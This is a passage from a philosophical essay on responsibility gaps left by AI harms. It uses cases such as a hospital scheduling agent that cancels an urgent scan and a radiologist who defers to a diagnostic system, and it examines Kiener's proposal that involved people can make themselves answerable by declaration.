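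Counting both sides' interests also limits the power. Some victims want to see somebody punished, and if only their interests counted, the argument might support a power to make oneself liable to punishment. Kiener replies that those who would be punished do not share this interest. Having to explain is a much lighter burden, so it is more plausible that the power to make oneself answerable is good for those who hold it too. Even so, the power can be unwelcome, because once everybody knows that the manager could make herself answerable, the patient may resent her for not doing it.

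A declaration today can make the manager answerable for last night's cancellation because it only obliges her to explain the cancellation from now on. Someone could likewise promise today to write an account of a battle fought years ago. The declaration does not make the manager the person who cancelled the scan, or make her decision to use the agent any worse than it was.

It is unclear why the manager would need a new power to do this. She could say, "I promise to find out why this happened and explain it to you." She would then owe the patient an explanation, and the patient could release her from it. Kiener's third step is therefore too strong if it means that only a new power could create the obligation. He would probably reply that a promise lacks the right connection with the harm. A journalist who made the same promise would owe the explanation only because she had given her word,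 whereas the manager would owe it as the person who put the agent in charge of the bookings. If that difference matters to the patient, taking responsibility is more than promising to explain, though it may still be a special kind of promise.

If promises need acceptance, perhaps declarations of responsibility do too, though Kiener does not emphasise this condition. A patient might want nothing to do with the manager, not even the small task of releasing her. It would be strange if the manager could create a moral relationship with the patient just by announcing it at the bedside.

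### A principle nobody could reasonably reject

Readers who doubt that interests can support powers directly may prefer Kiener's second argument, which uses Scanlon's contractualism. On this view, the correct moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Such principles usually require or forbid things, but the philosopher Gary Watson pointed out that they could also give people powers. He argued that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets people bind themselves by promising, because people need to coordinate, reassure one another and make commitments together.

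Kiener thinks no one could reasonably reject a principle that lets people make themselves answerable by declaration, provided it has two restrictions. First, a declaration creates only answerability, since someone might reasonably reject a principle that also exposed people to blame and punishment. Second, only people involved with the system can make such a declaration, since a harmed person might reasonably object if complete strangers could claim responsibility.

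There may be another objection to the principle. If the agent's supplier had been careless after all, and the hospital's popular manager took responsibility before anyone found out, the patient might stop asking questions. Kiener worries that strangers could draw attention away from those who ought to answer, but people involved in the harm can do this just as well, and probably more convincingly. The principle could address this by stating that one person's declaration never reduces what anybody else owes. With that addition, it is hard to see who could reasonably object.

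The second argument partly depends on the first, because it relies on the same answerability interests to show why people would want the principle. It also borrows from Scanlon, who explains promises differently. He thinks a promise binds because the person making it deliberately leads somebody who wants an assurance to rely on it. Chang (2020) remarks in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that if a general principle like this explains promising, there may be no need to call promising a power, although Watson thinks such principles already presuppose one.

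Scanlon's and Owens's accounts usually agree in the hospital case. The manager says she will answer for what happened, the patient counts on it, and the manager then owes an explanation. The accounts differ if the patient has heard too many assurances from the hospital to believe another. On Scanlon's account, the manager might then owe nothing, because she failed to assure the patient. On Owens's account, she still owes the explanation, provided the patient accepted the offer. Kiener's argument fits Owens's account better here, since a distrustful patient has at least as much reason as a trusting one to want a right to the explanation.

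### Who can use the power

Kiener argues that only people involved in developing or using the system can make themselves answerable for the harm it does, for two reasons. Their involvement puts them in a special position to explain what happened, and it makes their response mean something to the person harmed. Involvement alone does not make them responsible, or there would be no gap. He compares his condition with David Enoch's suggestion that people can take responsibility for things in the "penumbra" of their agency, such as the lorry driver's accident, but not for the movements of the planets. Kiener thinks involvement is a more definite test.

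Involvement comes in degrees, which he measures by proximity and relevance. Proximity is how close someone's conduct was to the harm in time or space, and relevance is how important their contribution was. The greater a person's proximity and relevance, the more likely they are to be able to satisfy the victim's answerability interest, and the more valuable their declaration is.

In the hospital case, the developer has little proximity because they finished work on the agent months earlier, perhaps in another country. But their contribution was highly relevant because it determined how the agent recognises duplicates. If anyone can explain why an urgent request looked like a copy of an older, routine one, it is probably the developer.

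The clinician, by contrast, booked the scan only hours before the agent cancelled it, and the patient knows her. But she used the system for its ordinary purpose, and Kiener notes that such users may contribute less to the outcome than the people who built the system. As a user, she could make herself answerable, but she could explain little except that she booked the scan and received a confirmation. She might do more good by following the patient's recovery.

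The manager was less directly involved in the cancellation than the clinician, but she chose the agent and let it cancel bookings without human approval. She can explain why the hospital uses it, what the trial showed and why staff check only a weekly sample of its changes. She can also change those arrangements, so she could meet an obligation to take precautions as well as one to explain. Her declaration would probably be worth the most to the patient, though she would need the developer's help to explain the agent's mistake.

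An engineer at another company who builds similar agents might read about the case in a newspaper and announce that she takes responsibility. She may understand the mistake better than the manager does, and the patient might be glad to hear from her as an expert. But she had nothing to do with this agent, so on Kiener's view her announcement doesn't make her answerable. The patient might find it puzzling or even insulting. So technical knowledge cannot be what gives people the power to make themselves answerable, even though it makes their answers better.

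Proximity and relevance are more useful for comparing people than for deciding who counts as involved, since even the finance director who approved the agent's budget and the technician who installed it had something to do with its use. Kiener also gives no rule for weighing proximity against relevance when they conflict, as they do for the developer and the clinician. This would be a serious problem if the measures decided whom to punish, but it is less serious for answerability, because several people can make themselves answerable and the patient can release those whose answers are of no use.

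### Does an interest in a power show that it exists?

Even if everyone would benefit from a power to take responsibility, it might be that nobody has one. Chang raises this problem for Owens by imagining people who want to be "top dog" in their neighbourhood. A power to bind themselves by reasons that frustrate their neighbours' plans would serve this interest, but clearly nobody has that power. According to Chang, Owens avoids the example by counting only interests that form part of a good life. Answerability interests would probably pass that test. But the restriction turns the argument into one about what is valuable, and as Chang says of a related view, "The goodness of something does not entail its existence."

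That remark concerns the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thinks normative powers are an exception. On his view, a sufficient justification for having such a power makes it real, because rational people respond to what is valuable. Chang doubts that anyone could then know which powers exist, since people might abuse a power so often that everyone would be better off without it. The power to take responsibility might be abused in this way if managers learned to say "I take responsibility" to end awkward conversations. On Raz's view, whether the power exists would depend partly on how often they did this.

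Owens and Kiener also argue in different directions. Owens starts from the fact that people make promises and take them seriously, and looks for the interest that explains this. If he has chosen the wrong interest, promises still bind, but for a reason someone else must find. Kiener starts from the interest and infers the power to make oneself answerable, so he needs an independent reason to think that declarations of responsibility bind people who were not responsible before.

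Suppose the lorry driver tells the child's parents that he takes responsibility for what happened. When they write to ask how fast he was going and whether their daughter said anything, he throws the letters away. He seems to have wronged them in a way that a driver who had made no such declaration would not have, even if that driver had also behaved badly. This suggests that his declaration changed what he owed them. It does not show that declaring responsibility is a power separate from promising, because he may simply have broken an implied promise to answer their questions.

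Another difficulty is that normative powers may depend on a social practice. Taylor reports that, for Owens, the power to promise exists only if people recognise it. She also suspects that social practices could explain much of what Owens explains by interests in being owed things. A practice has to be simple enough for people to see whether others are following it, so it will sometimes oblige people when nobody benefits. In an example from Owens's book, a father who has lost interest in his grown-up children still ought to keep in touch with them. Taylor adds that this could be true even if the children did not care either.

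Promising is old and familiar, and children learn early what a promise commits them to. Taking responsibility without fault is a less settled practice, and a patient may not know what the manager means by it. If normative powers depend on shared practices, Kiener's argument does more to show that people should develop this practice than that it already exists. A hospital could help by telling patients and staff exactly what such a declaration commits someone to.

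Bennett similarly cautions in his review that it may be good for people to act as though they had an obligation, or even to believe that they have one, when they have none. He reads Owens as trying to make promissory obligations intelligible rather than to justify them fully. The same worry applies to Kiener, since everyone might benefit if the manager behaved as though she owed the patient an answer, even if she owed nothing.

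Faggion (2026), in *Who believes in robust normative powers?*, traces the disagreement to a deeper one about whether normative powers are robust. A power is robust in Faggion's sense if a valid communication is enough to create an obligation, whether or not anybody benefits. The test case is Scanlon's story of a mother who promises her adult daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want it but accepts to avoid hurting her mother, who later finds out that it was unwanted. Scanlon thinks the mother is no longer bound, but defenders of robust powers think she is bound until her daughter releases her. Faggion asks what distinguishes an obligation like this, which does nobody any good, from a mere taboo.

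Defenders often reply that the mother must give the machine because she promised, and that the principle that people must keep promises is justified because it generally serves human interests. But then the principle will sometimes apply where the interests that justify it are absent, a familiar problem for theories that justify rules by their usual effects. The alternative is to say that having rights against one another is valuable in itself. Faggion thinks robust powers depend on this assumption and that moral philosophy has no neutral way to settle whether it is true.

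Kiener's argument also assumes that people have an interest in being owed an answer, apart from receiving one. Somebody who thinks that only the explanation matters will see little use for the power to make oneself answerable by declaration. Chang recalls the philosopher James Griffin saying, "I haven't made a promise since I was twelve years old." He made arrangements with people, and she suggests that good friendships may need nothing more. A patient with an honest and helpful manager might feel the same. But a right to an answer matters more between them than between friends, because the manager works for an institution with reasons to protect itself.

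Chang's main objection is that if a moral principle attaches an obligation to promising, then a person who promises only triggers the principle, just as someone who punches a stranger triggers a principle about making amends, and so has no special freedom over their reasons. Kiener can largely accept this. For his purpose, it matters that the manager would owe the patient an answer because she chose to owe one, and it makes little difference whether her choice works by triggering a principle.

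### Whether the duties would exist anyway

If the patient's interests are strong enough to support a power, they might also be strong enough to oblige the manager directly, which would make her declaration redundant. Kiener answers by distinguishing a normative interest, which is an interest in someone having an obligation, from a factual interest, which is an interest in what the person would actually do, such as explaining, apologising or visiting.

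Normative interests do not seem able to create obligations by themselves. I am not obliged to paint my neighbour's house, however much he would like me to be. But if an interest in an obligation does not create the obligation, why should an interest in a power create the power, as Kiener's main argument requires? The best answer is probably that an obligation to paint would burden me without my agreement, while the power to take responsibility burdens only those who use it. That makes the power much easier to justify, but one can still doubt whether justifying a power shows that it exists.

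Factual interests raise a stronger objection. Many people accept that we must help others when we can do so with little sacrifice, a principle Kiener associates with Peter Singer. The patient badly needs an explanation, and the manager can give one in an afternoon, so perhaps she already has a duty to give it. Kiener grants for the sake of argument that needs can create duties, but he doubts that they create the right ones.

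One of his reasons is that duties to help are usually imperfect, meaning that no particular person has a right to demand the help. If I ought to give to charity, that doesn't mean any one charity can insist on my money. The patient wants such a right, and control over it. This is a good reply where many people need help and the helper can choose among them. It is weaker in the hospital, where there is one patient and perhaps only one person who can explain the hospital's decision. A lone swimmer who sees a single child drowning has very little choice about whom to help, and many people would say that the child has a claim to be rescued.

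His other reason is that a need can't make the manager owe an apology, because apologising for something involves admitting responsibility for it. If she isn't responsible, she can express only regret. The patient's wish for an apology doesn't make one fitting, just as a wish to see the manager punished wouldn't make punishment fitting.

But this makes it harder to see how her declaration could help. She was not responsible when the agent cancelled the scan. By declaring herself answerable, she acquires obligations from then on, but an apology is usually for something the speaker has already done. If answerability is only a set of obligations, it is unclear why acquiring them this morning should make it fitting to apologise for last night. Kiener may be able to say that an involved person's apology acknowledges the harm and their part in it, without admitting fault. But then the apology may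 be fitting because of her involvement, not her declaration.

Kiener has a further reply that does not depend on claims or apologies. Suppose a friend who has often helped you needs help moving house. You may already be obliged to help, but a promise can still settle the details of a vague obligation, make it stricter and bring it into the open. In other cases you would have no obligation without the promise. He thinks the same is true of taking responsibility. With AI, many people may be able to help, so a declaration also makes it clear to the victim whom to ask.

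This is probably his most convincing answer. The developer, the manager and the clinician might each think that one of the others should talk to the patient, and a declaration would end the uncertainty. He is less convincing when he says that victims' needs will usually create no obligation. When injuries are severe, the need for an explanation is great and the burden of giving one is often small. In those cases the manager may already have to explain, and the declaration mainly gives the patient a firmer claim against a particular person.

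### How much of the gap it closes

Kiener says that the power can close an answerability gap but not necessarily a liability gap. The hospital could promise compensation separately, but the gap would be no smaller for anyone who thinks the patient deserves to see a guilty person face consequences.

Like the doctor who relies on a diagnostic system, the manager may be unable to say why the agent acted as it did. She could still owe the patient an honest attempt to find out, an account of her own decisions and an admission of what remains unknown. The patient would at least hear this from someone who was obliged to answer.

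The power to make oneself answerable can close a responsibility gap only if someone uses it. Kiener accepts that people may not, and that the gap may only become a little narrower. He suggests that institutions could require people to accept answerability in advance as a condition of some roles. He thinks this strict answerability would escape the objections to strict criminal liability because its burden is much lighter. It would also leave people less free to choose whether to be answerable, and he admits that even this could not guarantee that every gap closes.

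*“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), by Marc Champagne, who helped devise the blank check, gives a further reason for acting early. It argues that any pressure on developers must come before they release an autonomous robot, because afterwards they can excuse themselves by pointing out that nothing they did caused its particular decision. This is a good reason not to rely on declarations made after the harm, but it does not show that such declarations fail to bind. A developer who wants to escape responsibility can stay silent, but one who takes responsibility gives up that excuse, at least as a reason for refusing to explain.

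The proposal may also be useful to people who deny that responsibility gaps exist. Kiener suggests that they could treat taking responsibility as a transfer, in which one person becomes the main holder of a responsibility previously spread thinly and unclearly over a group. He later moved in this direction himself. In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) keeps the normative power but rejects the idea of responsibility gaps, proposing that AI harms leave an abundance of responsibility. If so, the developer, the manager and the clinician may all have owed the patient an answer before any of them spoke, and the manager's declaration would settle which of them the patient should ask first.

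## Whether people ought to take responsibility, and what follows if they do not

The power to make oneself answerable does not help the patient if the manager, the developer and the clinician all stay silent, and each has some reason to. Investigating takes time, injured patients can be angry, and lawyers tend to advise against anything that sounds like an admission. Promising doesn't raise this problem, because someone who avoids making promises usually wrongs nobody, but people need good reasons to use a power meant to close responsibility gaps.

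### A virtue without a name

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, compares two drivers with bad brakes. A child runs in front of each car, too close for even good brakes to help. One driver hits the child, feels terrible guilt and says he is responsible. The other just misses, feels lucky and thinks no more about it. Neither could control whether he hit the child, but Wolf thinks we judge them very differently, because the first shows a special virtue in taking responsibility. The comparison is slightly unfair to the second driver, who has no bereaved parents to face. The virtue is easier to see if both drivers hit a child, and one visits the parents while the other sends them a report proving that he could not have stopped.

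Wolf thinks people recognise this virtue without having a word for it. *Being Moved*, a thesis that compares it with Heidegger's idea of authenticity, describes it as both expecting and being willing to take responsibility for more than reason strictly requires. The expectation matters here because it comes before any harm. A manager with this virtue would introduce the scheduling agent knowing that she might have to sit down with an injured patient, and might keep a better record of her reasons.

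Two of Kiener's three reasons for taking responsibility come from Wolf. One is generosity, which is also part of Kiener's argument for the power. The other concerns identity. People affect one another by accident as well as on purpose, and Wolf sees value in acknowledging that we are "thoroughly in-the-world" in this way. Someone who answers only for what they intended or could have prevented disowns much of what they do to others. Kiener infers that people who cause harm without being at fault should take responsibility to express that their agency made a moral difference.

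The appeal to identity is stronger for the lorry driver, who was holding the wheel, than for the manager. The manager could also acknowledge her part in the injury privately, without speaking to the patient. Generosity gives her a reason to speak, but it doesn't entitle the patient to demand anything. Similarly, a mean person has a bad character, but nobody in particular can complain of not getting a present from them.

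### From virtue to duty

Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, agrees with Williams that the lorry driver's agent-regret is appropriate, but concludes from it that the driver, though not responsible for the child's death, may have a moral duty to take responsibility for it. The death lies in the penumbra of his agency, just outside what he controls. Wolf discusses only what people do inadvertently, but Enoch extends the penumbra to the actions of one's child or country. On this view, a driver who walks away is still not responsible for the death, but he has done wrong by leaving the parents with nobody who answers for it.

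Kiener's remaining reason is a duty of this kind. He thinks it applies at least when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility. He cites Adam Smith, who wrote that people regard failing to apologize or atone in such cases as "the highest brutality". Silence can humiliate the injured person by suggesting that the injury hardly matters.

The patient's injury is severe, but with AI somebody else could usually take responsibility. The manager can point to the developer, who understands the agent better, and the developer can point to the manager, who chose to use it. If the duty arises only when there is nobody else, neither of them has it, because the other could take responsibility, and the patient gets no answer. Kiener says the duty exists "at least" when there is nobody else, so he could extend it to cases like this one, but he would then need to explain how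 it falls on a group.

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg 2026) gives one explanation, which draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel held that people share a responsibility for discovering common problems and making sure somebody has the task of solving them. In the hospital case, this would require the developer, the manager and the clinician to talk to one another and settle who goes to the patient. None of them could excuse themselves just by naming the other two.

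If the manager has a duty to make herself answerable, perhaps she is answerable already and there was never a gap. Enoch and Kiener both deny this, because a person can have a duty to use a normative power before that power has taken effect. For example, someone who has contracted to sell a house must sign the transfer, but the buyer does not own the house until the seller signs.

The example supports them, but it also shows how much a duty changes. A buyer with a binding contract is in a far better position than a stranger who likes the house. Likewise, if the patient can insist that the manager make herself answerable, the patient already has most of what the declaration would provide. If the three people have the duty only jointly, the patient still can't demand an answer from any one of them, and a declaration would change more. The argument for a duty therefore creates a problem for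 Kiener, because the more firmly the duty binds a particular person, the less of the gap is left for that person to close at will.

### Parents, dogs and software

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, tries to explain why such duties fall on some people rather than others. In one example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. People expect the child's parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Yet the parents didn't pour the gravy and may have done nothing wrong. Dog owners are in a similar position when their dog bites a passer-by, and so are employees of a company that pollutes a river.

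Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement". It exists when a person cannot say clearly where their own agency ends and another's begins. For instance, parents have shaped how their child behaves, even though the child acts independently. An entangled person has reason to do some of what a culpable person would have to do, such as apologising and making amends. Weak entanglements provide only a reason, which other considerations may outweigh, but strong ones create obligations, and refusing to meet these can be a further wrong. The strength depends on how important the connection is to the person's identity, so being a parent usually creates a stronger entanglement than being a citizen.

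In Goetze's view, the people who build autonomous systems are entangled with what the systems do. They choose training data, design the rewards and decide when training is finished, so their intentions continue to shape the system's behaviour even when they can't predict it. They are also often best placed to foresee harm and correct its causes. Goetze concludes that they must take responsibility for harm even though they are not to blame for it. If an autonomous weapon wrongly killed a child, its developers might owe the family an apology and an explanation, and should change the system or perhaps stop doing military work. The politicians who authorised the weapon and the soldiers who used it are entangled too.

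An advantage of this approach is that it starts from something people already do. If a patient has never heard of taking responsibility without fault, the manager can explain that she is doing what a dog's owner does. But parents and dog owners also have authority over the child or the dog, and a standing duty to supervise it, which may explain their apologies better than any uncertainty about whose agency was involved. The hospital case involves little such uncertainty, since we know what each person did.

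Identity is also an odd measure of what someone owes. Suppose two developers contributed equally to the scheduling agent, but one loves the work and the other does it to pay the rent. The second would have a weaker entanglement and so would seem to have a weaker duty to the patient. Goetze can reply that being a computing professional is a morally important part of both their identities, however they feel about it. That is more plausible, but then the duty seems to come from the professional role.

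### Relationships and trustworthiness

In 2025 Niël Conradie and Saskia Nagel argued that taking responsibility can be justified even where nobody could rightly hold the person responsible, because relationships and the trustworthiness of the wider system depend on it. On their account, whether others may hold the manager responsible depends on what she controlled and knew before the agent cancelled the scan, but whether she has good reason to take responsibility can also depend on what comes afterwards. The patient will need more scans, probably at the same hospital and through the same booking system. If nobody there takes responsibility for this failure, the patient has little reason to rely on the staff next time.

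This gives the manager a reason that doesn't depend on unusual generosity. It also explains why a correct statement that the manager was not at fault might leave the patient dissatisfied, since it covers only the manager's past conduct and not what she will do now.

However, a system can be trusted without being trustworthy. A sympathetic speech at the bedside might restore the patient's confidence while the agent went on cancelling urgent scans. The system becomes more trustworthy only if somebody investigates and changes it. The argument therefore favours declarations by people with the authority to do that, and does less to support one by the clinician, even if the patient likes her. A new manager could improve the system just as well as the old one, which suggests that trustworthiness depends more on who holds the job now than on who was involved in the harm. The relationship with the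 patient is different, because the patient may care a great deal that the person who chose the agent comes in person.

The conclusion also does not establish a duty. Taking responsibility can be justified in the sense that the manager would not be confused or unreasonable to do so. Whether she must do so depends on how much damage her silence would cause and whether the hospital could prevent that damage another way, such as by publishing the agent's error rate and paying for an outside review.

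### Sharing out a radiologist's mistake

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, apply these ideas to opaque diagnostic systems. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have trusted his own judgement.

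It is hard to say what he should have done differently. He could have asked a colleague, but Lang and colleagues point out that a second human may share the biases that misled the first. They mention a Google system for reading mammograms that missed 9.4 per cent fewer cancers than American radiologists usually do. In tests, it also missed a cancer that all six radiologists had found. A doctor who always defers to such a system will therefore sometimes be wrong where his own judgement would have been right, even if his patients do better on average.

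Lang and colleagues propose that the people behind the system should voluntarily divide four responsibilities that no one holds because the system is opaque. The hospital and its clinicians should take responsibility for explaining the system's conclusions to patients and making up for harm it has already done. The developers and their companies should take responsibility for anticipating its errors and preventing them from happening again. This division follows each group's ordinary duties, since programmers already fix bugs and doctors already talk to patients. It also encourages the qualities people want in each group, such as care in developers and honesty in clinicians.

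Lang and colleagues think preventing a repetition is owed to the past victim as well as to future patients. In 2012 a New York hospital mistakenly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital then introduced a discharge policy with additional checklists. Lang and colleagues see the policy as partly amends to the boy and his family, because his death thereby helped to protect others.

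But some of the four responsibilities are impossible to carry out in full. Lang and colleagues themselves identify the gaps by noting that people can't have a duty to do what they cannot do, and nobody can explain how an opaque system reached its diagnosis. If the hospital volunteers, it can take on only the same smaller duty as the manager, which is to account for its own decisions. The developers can retrain the system on its mistakes, which may improve its accuracy but won't guarantee that it never repeats them.

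The words Lang and colleagues suggest for the radiologist cause a different problem. He would tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that he did not recommend a biopsy, and that this caused grave harm. That much is accurate, but he would then recall his responsibility for the patient's health and say, "I am sorry to have failed in that charge." If he had good reason to defer to the system, it is misleading to call this a failure. They even allow that a person might take responsibility by saying "it was my fault" without believing it. This goes well beyond Kiener's proposal and brings back the main difficulty with the blank check.

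### Blame for refusing

Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong, but not blameworthy, for the radiologist to say nothing. They borrow the idea of "forced supererogation" from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, like giving a kidney to a stranger, and a person who declines to perform it normally does nothing wrong. In Cohen's cases, however, the person must either do something especially praiseworthy or do something wrong, though nobody may blame them for the wrong.

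Lang and colleagues think refusing is wrong because everyone involved knew that the system would create responsibility gaps and chose to use it anyway. They add that refusing may make clinicians complacent and companies callous. But they call the refusal blameless because the radiologist was not to blame for the misdiagnosis, and this doesn't follow, since the misdiagnosis and the refusal are separate acts. The radiologist knows that he is refusing to talk to the patient, though he could not have known that the system was wrong about the tumour.

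If it is wrong for the radiologist to refuse, he needs an excuse. Having to make a very heavy sacrifice might be one, which is presumably why nobody blames people for failing to be heroes. An honest explanation could expose him to a lawsuit, for example. Lang and colleagues reply that a more accurate system should reduce errors, and so legal risk, overall. This may reassure the hospital, which treats thousands of patients, but it is little comfort to a doctor whom one family might sue. If explaining would mean only an uncomfortable hour, he has no excuse, and the patient can fairly blame him for refusing.

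A radiologist who does not give the patient an answer is to blame for that failure. How much blame they deserve should depend on how badly the patient needed an answer and how easily the radiologist could have given one. So a duty to take responsibility can make people blameworthy after a faultless accident, but only for what they do next, and there is still no one to blame for the misdiagnosis itself.

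The claim that those who use an opaque system have chosen their own ignorance is also in some tension with the claim that there is a responsibility gap. Lang and colleagues rely on Holly Smith's notion of a "benighting act", in which a person culpably makes themselves less able to know something. They argue that doctors who use the system give up insight into their diagnoses, while doctors who refuse it keep their human errors and biases, so both are culpably ignorant of something. But if the radiologist's ignorance were culpable, he might be to blame for the misdiagnosis, and there would be no gap. It is simpler to say that he was right to use the better method, and that people who knowingly use a method that will injure some patients ought to help those patients afterwards.

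### Who volunteers

Lang and colleagues insist that no individual should be "taking the rap" alone, but a voluntary arrangement cannot ensure this. Suppose the developer's company refuses to discuss the cancelled scan and the hospital's lawyers tell the manager to say nothing. That leaves the clinician, who sees the patient every week, to take responsibility alone. If people take responsibility out of virtue, the burden will fall on whoever is most conscientious, and that person may have had little say in the decision to use the agent.

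The others don't increase her obligations by refusing, though Kiener's condition for a duty might seem to let them. It obliges her to take responsibility when nobody else can do so in a meaningful way, and the others still can. They are choosing not to, so their part doesn't pass to her. She may owe the patient an account of what she did and some help in getting answers from the others, but she can't redesign the agent or offer compensation, and she would be unwise to promise either.

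Buddeberg recalls Iris Marion Young's observation, in her work on exploitation by companies, that people escape responsibility by pleading ignorance, hiding behind their employers or pointing to their own powerlessness. Some of these pleas are true. A junior clinician may have no power over the hospital's software, but this is rarely true of the hospital's managers. An organisation can also hide behind its staff by letting those at the bedside apologise so that nobody more senior has to. Hospitals could prevent this by applying Kiener's idea of compulsory answerability to senior posts.

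### Empty and mistaken declarations

Suppose the hospital's chief executive announces on television that the hospital "takes full responsibility", and then refuses to meet the patient. Even if she never meant to do anything, the patient can hold her to her statement if viewers could reasonably understand her as committing herself. An insincere promise is still binding, and the same should be true of insincerely taking responsibility.

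A declaration is empty if it commits nobody to anything. The chief executive might speak too vaguely for the patient to tell who is supposed to explain what, or might add that a supplier is at fault and that she can't comment further. A declaration may also be empty if everyone has heard the phrase so often that they no longer take it as a commitment. The patient could test it by asking for a named person and a date for a meeting.

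A sincere declaration can do harm as well, if the speaker accepts too much responsibility. If the radiologist says the misdiagnosis was his fault, the hospital may retrain him and leave the diagnostic system unchanged. The next doctor who disagrees with the system would then face the same choice with no better information. The radiologist would help later patients more by reporting that he suspected cancer but deferred to the system, and explaining why.

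## The view that responsible people already exist

Kiener (2022) assumes that some AI systems cause harm for which nobody is responsible, but several philosophers reject this. If they are right, at least one of the three people in the hospital case was responsible for the cancelled scan before anybody offered to take responsibility, so there was no gap for a declaration to close.

### Denials of the gap

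Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, traces the idea of a gap to a mistaken picture of how technology develops. Matthias and Sparrow write as though research leads inevitably to useful machines that nobody can control, but engineers, funders, regulators and the public all influence what gets built. In 2012, for example, a US Department of Defense report suggested shifting emphasis from autonomous robots to robots that support human decisions. Johnson adds that accepting machines nobody controls is a separate decision from accepting that nobody is responsible for them. She understands accountability as a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation, and thinks that shared norms and expectations settle who owes what, so a gap could still open, but only if people let it.

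Society could have decided in advance who must account for a scheduling agent's mistakes, but if it didn't, the patient still has nobody to ask. People can also choose an unfair arrangement, which was Sparrow's worry about making the officer responsible by decree.

Johannes Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, but argues that the commander of an autonomous weapon has enough of it. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), he thinks a commander who has no control over a certain harm still controls the risk of that harm. Likewise, the hospital manager could not control whether the agent cancelled this scan, but she controlled whether patients risked losing scans to it. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion about a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly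 injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew he might have one and drove anyway. The example works partly because driving in that condition seems careless. If his doctors had told him the seizures were under control, he would be much more like the lorry driver, and it would be harder to say what he had done to deserve punishment.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology has created a responsibility gap. He criticises both pessimists who want to stop developing autonomous systems and optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that it exists. According to Oimann and Tollon, he sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, and we can hold someone responsible by asking them for an answer as well as by getting angry with them. So even if nobody deserves the patient's anger,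 the patient may still have somebody to question. This is a good reply to anyone who equates responsibility with blame, but it leaves open who owes the patient an answer and why.

### Answerable without fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI usually leaves many people responsible for a harm, because responsibility in the form of answerability does not require fault. He proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. There may be other ways of becoming answerable.

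People who are obliged to guard against a harm can take every precaution the obligation requires and still cause the harm through bad luck. Kiener thinks they are then answerable for it, and he calls this strict answerability. His main example is the lorry driver, who killed the child and, like anyone who drives, had to guard against hitting people. Unlike someone under strict liability, a strictly answerable person can escape blame and punishment by showing that they took due care. They still have to answer, but their answer may be that they took due care.

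Answering for an action means giving the reasons one acted on, including what seemed good about acting that way. An eyewitness could report the accident in more detail than the driver but would not be answering for it. If everyone knows that the driver was careful, he may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it, because he would also be assuring them that he meant no harm and respects their child's rights.

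### The next best thing

Most philosophers do not recognise strict answerability as a kind of moral responsibility, so Kiener needs an argument for it. He starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason someone fails to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Suppose a parent has reason to take the children to the beach today but doesn't, perhaps with a good excuse. The parent then has reason to go tomorrow, make it up to the children in another way, or at least apologise. Kiener thinks that anyone who sees themselves as a moral and rational being has to accept this, because such a being could not simply dismiss a reason that applied to it.

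Kiener then asks what the next best thing would be for the lorry driver, whose precautions failed to keep the child safe. The driver clearly mustn't dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. That would be disrespectful and would add an expressive harm, which is the harm someone does by responding badly after causing an injury. The driver avoids this by accepting that the accident has connected him with the parents and that they may demand an answer. The accident harmed only the parents' side, and the right to demand an answer gives them something back. Kiener thinks the driver's answerability best explains how the driver ought to behave, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the driver is answerable.

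The argument's doubtful step is from Gardner's example to the driver. The parent did not do what there was reason to do, but the driver did everything his obligation to take care required. A parent who promised only to try to get to the beach, and did try, would not owe the children another trip. Kiener replies that the driver failed in a different sense, because his precautions did not achieve the outcome they aimed at. This seems to appeal to a further reason, that the child should not die, which applied equally to the passenger in the cab. If so, the driver differs from the passenger mainly in having caused the death, and his obligation to guard against it explains less than Kiener suggests.

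The appeal to disrespect is more convincing, but it shows only that the driver owes the parents something after the accident. A sceptic could say that the driver has acquired a new duty without being responsible for what happened, like a walker who finds an injured stranger. Kiener says that it doesn't matter for his purposes whether such duties are new or are what remains of old ones, but it does matter for deciding whether there was a gap. His best reply is probably that the walker owes the stranger help, whereas the driver owes an account of his own conduct, and that owing such an account is a large part of what people mean by being responsible.

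### Carol and Dan

Many people contribute to what an AI system does, whereas a lorry has one driver. Kiener therefore imagines that an engineer, Carol, and the operator of a self-driving car, Dan, both contribute to a crash involving the car. He supposes that neither is at fault, and varies how their contributions lead to the crash.

In the first version, Carol has tested the car's software rigorously, but an unexpected anomaly in how it processes data makes the car accelerate. Dan has chosen driving settings that, unknown to him, also make it accelerate. Either cause alone would have been enough for the crash. This is symmetric overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets strike a victim at the same moment and either would have killed. Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash. He relies on Michael Zimmerman's point that each person's responsibility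 doesn't shrink when more people share it, as a slice of pie would. Carol is therefore fully responsible, even though Dan is responsible too. His part in causing the crash doesn't justify or excuse anything she did, so it gives her no reason to refuse to answer for it.

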